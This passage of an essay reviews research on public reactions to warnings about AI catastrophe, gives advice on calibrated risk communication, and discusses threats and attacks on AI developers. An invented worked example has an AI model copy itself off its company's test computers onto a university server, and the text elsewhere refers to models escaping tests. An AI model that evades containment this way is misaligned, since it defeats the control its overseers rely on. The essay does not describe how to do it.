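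Participants in the first round supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A script that makes catastrophe more believable may therefore add little support for these measures, most of which are ordinary regulation. It could have more effect on support for drastic measures, but the groups heard about few of those. Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and this concern led most of them to support a binding international agreement, though they were not choosing between an agreement and force.

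### A public event at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what attendees thought before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions from the audience.

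About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if AI companies continued largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers recorded each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median jumped when the middle answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

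The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and its initial median was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Its answers are therefore almost no guide to the general public's views. The study also had no control group, so some people may have raised their estimates because they sensed that the speaker wanted them to, or because answering the question once had made them think about it. Forty people completed only the first survey, perhaps because some were unimpressed and left early. If their views did not change, including them would lower the average increase to about 4.4 points.

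People who had heard little about the subject changed most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average increase was 12 points. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised an estimate and two lowered theirs. This fits the idea that warnings have more effect when they are new. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just learned a great deal might have realised how little they had known before.

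Agreement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent. The survey had no question about what governments should do about the risk. That was a missed opportunity, because an audience with a median estimate of 70 percent is a good group in which to test whether belief in a coming catastrophe makes people accept extraordinary measures.

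### Whether worried people want different rules

People who see AI as dangerous might want stricter rules, or they might want someone more powerful to make the rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied both preferences with a preregistered survey, conducted in December 2025, of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

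Respondents made nine choices between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

People's choices depended most on whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent of the time. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were only about a quarter as large. Americans, however, had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

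The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, and among those who thought its consequences were unpredictable. Perceived risk had much less effect on who people wanted to make the rules, or on whether they wanted national or international rules. Support for international rules depended more on whether people were generally willing to work with other countries, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty.

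Respondents who saw AI as risky did not have a much stronger preference for government control over control by firms than other respondents did. This is modest evidence against a general link between perceived threat and a desire for state authority. But respondents could not choose between a legislature and a president ruling by decree, and de Blok and Werner found that flood threats affected that choice.

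Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals, but not how risky people thought AI was, so the links with perceived risk are only correlations. The proposals also concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so respondents may have been thinking of unfair dismissals or wrongful arrests rather than human extinction.

### How few tests ask about extraordinary measures

The table shows what each test measured. "Worry" includes perceived threat as well as anxiety, and most of the tests measured only perceived threat.

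| Test | Design | Worry | Priority | Support for regulation | Extraordinary measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Randomised texts and pictures | No | No | No | A ban on AI |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Randomised headlines | Yes | No | Asked, but effects not in the article | None reported |
| Articles for and against AI, 2024 | Randomised articles | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Ranking of messages | No | Only which message would make people act | No | No |
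| Engagious | Focus groups | Yes | No | Yes | A kill switch and a treaty |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after an event | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wilson | Self-reported change | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Randomised proposals, no warning | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only Bingaman and colleagues clearly combined a randomised warning with a question about a drastic measure, and their warning was one sentence long. None of the tests included a question about detention without charge, rule by decree or an attack on another country. The tiny studies of a strike on a Chinese AI project included questions about force, but had no milder scenario for comparison.

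More recent work has not filled the gap. For example, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* describes two German experiments that compare texts about AI's risks with texts about its progress. But the experiments measure how people evaluate AI as a source of scientific information, not which policies they want.

The older results may also be out of date. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that in five polls that year, between 55 and 77 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. AI agents also carried out a series of break-ins that year. A new warning might have less effect because the public is already wary, or more effect because recent events make it believable.

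A useful experiment would randomly assign people to read about extinction, AI's present harms or something unrelated, then ask everyone about safety tests, a pause, a treaty, emergency powers and a strike. It should also vary whether participants are told that each measure would work. Detecting changes in support for unpopular measures would require large samples. If 5 percent of the public supported detaining AI engineers without charge, researchers would need about 1,060 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 8 percent. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had about that many in each group, so a test of this size is feasible.

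## How to warn about AI catastrophe without encouraging overreaction

Few tests of AI warnings include questions about extraordinary measures, so anyone writing a warning now must rely mostly on advice from research on health, weather, climate and terrorism. The table lists seven choices a communicator faces, with the evidence for each.

| Choice | Where the evidence comes from | Any test on AI? | Strength of the evidence |
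|---|---|---|---|
| State the probability and its range | Climate reports, official statistics | No | Good for understanding, fair for trust |
| Say what would change the estimate | Vaccine announcements, the 1976 swine flu scare | No | Modest |
| Pair the danger with a feasible, proportionate action | Health warnings | Polls and focus groups only | Good for health, modest for AI |
| Argue for the measure separately | One climate experiment | No | Weak |
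| Name costs, alternatives, time limits and review | AI polls, the history of emergency laws | Alternatives only | Good for alternatives, weak for the rest |
| Describe a shared hazard, where that is accurate | Terrorism research | No direct comparison | Modest |
| Choose a messenger the audience will believe | Persuasion research, focus groups | Focus groups only | Modest |

### Stating the odds

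Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 percent, but the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers of statements from its reports typically took the phrase to mean something much lower. In a later study in 24 countries, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the words were accompanied by a number. "AI could kill everyone" is even vaguer, since people can agree with it whether they put the chance at 1 percent or 90 percent.

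Communicators often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found only a small drop in trust, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. But the study used facts such as unemployment figures, where the range comes from measurement. Estimates of AI risk vary because experts disagree, and the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people trust conflicting experts less than experts who agree that a matter is uncertain. Admitting uncertainty about AI risk may therefore reduce trust more than the 2020 study suggests.

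Anyone who cites a probability of AI catastrophe should at least say whose estimate it is, what period it covers and what it assumes. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or a similar disaster, while the audience at Soares's Harvard event started at 50 percent. Either number would mislead people who did not know where it came from.

It also helps to say in advance what evidence would change the risk estimate. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. No pandemic came. Health workers had vaccinated about 45 million people by December, when the government stopped because of reports linking the vaccine to a rare paralytic disorder. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised officials for not planning when to reconsider.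 The government could also have stockpiled the vaccine and started vaccinating only if the virus spread.

Batteux and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea in *The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. British adults read an announcement about COVID-19 vaccines that sounded either certain or uncertain, then learned of evidence that contradicted it. Those who had read the certain version were more disillusioned. Someone warning about AI could likewise say, for instance, that their risk estimate will fall if new models repeatedly fail to escape from independent tests.

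### False alarms and lost trust

Suppose a scientist correctly puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent a year and repeats the warning every year for a decade. There is a 74 percent chance (0.97¹⁰) that no catastrophe will happen in that time, in which case many people will conclude that the scientist was wrong.

Weather researchers have studied the damage false alarms do. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with higher false-alarm rates. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rate went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. But Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found that South Carolina residents who had recently been ordered to evacuate for hurricanes that missed them mostly did not discount the next order as a result. People seem to forgive a false alarm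 if they can see that the danger was real.

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc ran an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Advice with a very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no clear difference. Adding the probability of frost made participants more willing to follow the advice and improved their decisions. This is a good reason to give probabilities in any repeated warning, although drivers and road crews learn within hours whether it froze, and people warned about AI catastrophe may not find out so quickly whether the warning was right.

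It is harder to build a record of accurate warnings about human extinction, because nobody would survive to see that a warning had been correct. A forecaster can build a record only on smaller predictions, such as when models will be able to copy themselves to other computers. Announcing a deadline is particularly risky. If the ministers in the hypothetical case said that the foreign project would end human control "within weeks", and it did not, people would be less likely to believe them the next time they asked for help.

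### Connecting the danger to a measure

The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's manual *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* recommends giving people something useful to do, because action restores a sense of control. Health research on efficacy supports this. In a warning about AI, the nearest equivalent is to name a law that would reduce the danger and explain how citizens can lawfully support it.

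A proposed law needs its own argument, because a high risk does not show that the law would reduce it. If a warning mixes the danger with the remedy, people who dislike the remedy may also doubt the danger. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, gave Americans the same scientific statement about rising temperatures with different remedies. Fifty-five percent of Republicans accepted the statement when the remedy relied on the free market, but only 22 percent did when it was government regulation. This was a single experiment about climate, but some conservatives may well react to AI regulation in the same way. A warning can still include a remedy, as the efficacy research suggests, as long as the danger and the remedy each have their own evidence.

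The advice to mention alternatives has the best evidence from AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a temporary ban was two thirds lower when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation. Campaigners who want a ban are therefore tempted to leave standards out, but readers who don't know about them cannot judge whether a ban is excessive.

Time limits on emergency powers are sensible but easy to undo. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date gives more protection if the government has to publish its evidence before a new vote. It is not known whether mentioning an expiry date makes people more careful about granting emergency powers or just more comfortable with them.

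### The rival and the messenger

Terrorism research suggests that naming a hostile group increases support for harsh measures beyond the effect of the danger itself. This is a reason to describe an AI that might escape its makers as a hazard to every country. If the danger is that a rival government will *use* AI to dominate others, calling it a shared hazard would be false, and the communicator has to name the rival. Describing AI as a shared hazard does not rule out force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes telling North Korea that the United States and China would both be terrified of an illegal data centre there and would destroy it.

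The messenger matters partly because audiences consider what a speaker has to gain. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster and her colleagues found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for tougher courts than for more lenient ones. Employees who give up a job to warn about AI may be more persuasive for the same reason. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His resignation went viral, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had been saying much the same without such a reaction. A single case is weak evidence, because much else could explain the reaction. Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups did not trust warnings from company leaders, and bin Oslan found some signs that Republicans discount a Democratic source. A warning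 therefore probably needs messengers from more than one camp.

### One warning in two versions

The following case is invented. An AI model copies itself from a company's test computers to a university server, where engineers delete it four hours later. A government panel of 20 scientists estimates the chance that, within a year, such a model will escape for good and kill about ten million people. Their median estimate is 3 percent, and individual estimates range from 0.1 to 15 percent. The panel expects a 90-day halt to the training of larger models to cut the risk to 2 percent at a cost of $4 billion. It expects security checks without a halt to cut the risk to 2.5 percent at a cost of $500 million. A Chinese company has had a similar escape.

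Both versions of the warning fit these facts, though the alarming one leaves several out.

| Alarming version | Calibrated version | What the change is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI has broken out of its laboratory." | "Last month an AI model copied itself to a university server. Engineers deleted the copy four hours later." | Give readers an event they can check, so that later details do not look like a retraction |
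| "Scientists say the risk that the next one kills ten million people could be 15 percent." | "If nothing changes, the typical scientist on a panel of 20 sees a 3 percent chance that an escaped AI kills ten million people within a year. Their estimates range from 0.1 to 15 percent." | Keep the full severity, but replace the most extreme estimate with the middle one and show the disagreement |
| | "We will lower this figure if models fail to escape from improved test computers, and raise it if another gets out." | Let readers see that a later change follows the evidence |
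| "China is building the same technology." | "A Chinese company has had a similar escape, and people there face the same danger." | Avoid suggesting an enemy plan that the facts do not support |
| "We must halt AI training before it is too late." | "We propose a 90-day halt to training larger models, which the panel expects to cut the risk to 2 percent." | Tie the measure to its effect, and make clear that it covers nothing else |
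| | "It would cost $4 billion. Security checks alone would cost $500 million and cut the risk to 2.5 percent. The halt ends after 90 days unless parliament reviews the evidence and renews it." | Let readers compare a milder option, and make the power expire |
| | "If you agree, ask your representative to vote for it. Threats and attacks would protect nobody." | Offer a lawful way to act and rule out violence |

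The calibrated version makes at least as strong a case for action, but it does not support detaining engineers or bombing China. The halt would save 100,000 lives in expectation at about $40,000 each. Going from security checks to a halt would save 50,000 of those lives at $70,000 each, while American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million.

Some readers will take "3 percent" to mean "almost certainly fine", so a comparison can help. A 3 percent chance of ten million deaths is 300,000 expected deaths, more than seven times the number of people who die on American roads in a year. The alarming version may still spread further, since the gloomy message in the 63-country climate experiment increased people's willingness to share a fact more than any other message did.

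### Threats and attacks on AI developers

The clearest case of violence linked to fear of AI catastrophe is an attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the house, then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters, saying he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), police found him with kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports from the federal complaint that the document also mentioned humanity's "impending extinction".

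He has pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said at a July hearing that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The alleged document is evidence of what he feared, but it cannot show whether he would have become violent over something else if he had never read about AI.

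The motives in other incidents are less clear or have little to do with extinction:

- In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone associated with the protest group Stop AI. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quotes a statement by another group, PauseAI US, condemning the threat.
- On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre. A note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" was the only immediate sign of a motive, according to Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*.
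- Two days after the firebombing, there was gunfire at Altman's home. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, reports that the authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI, but it was unclear whether Altman was the target of the second.
- That same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic allegedly threatened its employees' children over a supposed theft, as Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, report from records.

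In April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported no clear trend, but by July Ellis and colleagues were describing a surge in violent rhetoric and threats. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, traces violent opposition to AI mainly to economic, environmental and quality-of-life concerns. The threat it found most often online was sabotage of data centres.

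Very few people who fear AI become violent. Based on a Quinnipiac poll, about 100 million American adults are very concerned about human survival. If even one in ten million of them turned to violence, there would be ten attackers, so anyone addressing the whole public has to consider how the least stable readers might take a message.

### What advocates of strong measures say about violence

Organisations that want to stop or slow AI condemned the attack on Altman's home at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) calls it "utterly indefensible". The suspect had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none contained an explicit call to violence, that moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one, and that he had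 no role in the organisation. PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. That is plausible, but if the allegations are true, contact with such a movement did not stop this suspect.

Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, argues that individual violence could not prevent it. If an attacker stopped one executive or company, others would buy the same chips and continue, delaying human extinction only slightly. In the formula for overreaction, Δ*p* is then close to zero, so no estimate of the harm *H* can justify the attack. *Are you saying we should panic?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, his book with Soares, adds that people who expect believers to be violent seem not to have asked whether violence would help. *You can't trust violence*, by another advocate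 of reducing AI risk, predicts that terrorism would discredit the movement, justify crackdowns on dissent and make international cooperation harder.

This argument gives people who believe the worst forecasts a reason to reject violence without changing their minds about AI. It is incomplete by itself, because someone might convince himself that a particular attack would buy useful time. PauseAI's position that violence is wrong does not depend on what an attack would achieve, and a warning can include both.

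Yudkowsky supports the use of force by states. He wants a treaty that would put the chips used for advanced AI under international supervision, and in 2023 he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argues that this is different in kind from an attack by a lone individual because lawful force is predictable, so a country can avoid it by obeying the treaty, and because it could work, since it would apply everywhere. He also thinks blunt language makes war less likely, because governments have started wars after misreading polite warnings.

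Yudkowsky is right that calling for an enforceable treaty is not inciting a crime, and critics who accuse him of wanting to bomb ordinary data centres misstate his proposal. But a lawful strike on a data centre can still be an overreaction. He expects that North Korea would not answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons. If he is wrong, the strike could kill millions, a risk that only someone who thinks the data centre is very likely to be deadly would accept.

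### Whether alarm or calm does more harm

After the firebombing, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, told "doomers" to "take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Altman also asked people to tone down the debate. Critics replied that AI executives had made frightening predictions themselves, and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asks who first made the debate so heated. Fortune (2026) partly attributes the backlash to executives' predictions, including a warning by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

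People who want calmer warnings fear panic, abuse of power and violence. Panic is the weakest concern. Since the 1950s, sociologists such as E. L. Quarantelli have found that people in disasters seldom panic and usually help one another. Officials who expect panic can do more damage than panic itself. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans moved police from rescue work to stopping looters, amid exaggerated rumours of violence. Abuse of power is a more serious concern, since fear for their health made people more willing to suspend democratic procedures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

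Treating peaceful critics as a threat could also produce the violence it is meant to prevent. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) says that anti-technology extremists of different ideologies share a sense of apocalyptic urgency, which supports some of the concern about alarming language. But *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) recommends protecting likely targets and engaging with lawful critics, because repressing those critics would confirm what the extremists say about the system.

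Those who think governments are doing too little can point to the harm of false reassurance. In 2009, weeks of small earthquakes frightened residents of L'Aquila, Italy. A civil protection official said on television that scientists saw no danger, and agreed that they should relax with a glass of wine. Six days after experts met to discuss the tremors, an earthquake killed more than 300 people, some of whom had stayed indoors because they felt reassured. Courts convicted the official of manslaughter.

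In the invented warning, the better tone depends on how much the halt would reduce the risk. Suppose calmer wording lowers the chance that parliament passes the halt from 50 to 40 percent, resulting in 10,000 more expected deaths. Suppose also that alarming wording adds one percentage point to the chance of an abuse of power as harmful as 20,000 deaths, which is an expected harm equal to 200 deaths. Alarming wording then looks far better. But if the halt would reduce the risk by only a hundredth as much, calmer wording results in 100 more expected deaths and is the better choice. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe will therefore disagree about tone even if they share the same values.

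Anyone sure of a danger could use the same arithmetic to justify exaggerating it, and audiences who noticed would discount true warnings along with false ones. Most people who object to softening warnings are not asking for exaggeration. Soares would be softening his warning if he gave only the 5 percent median from the survey of AI researchers. He can give his own much higher estimate, explain why he holds it, and add that most of the researchers surveyed gave a lower one.
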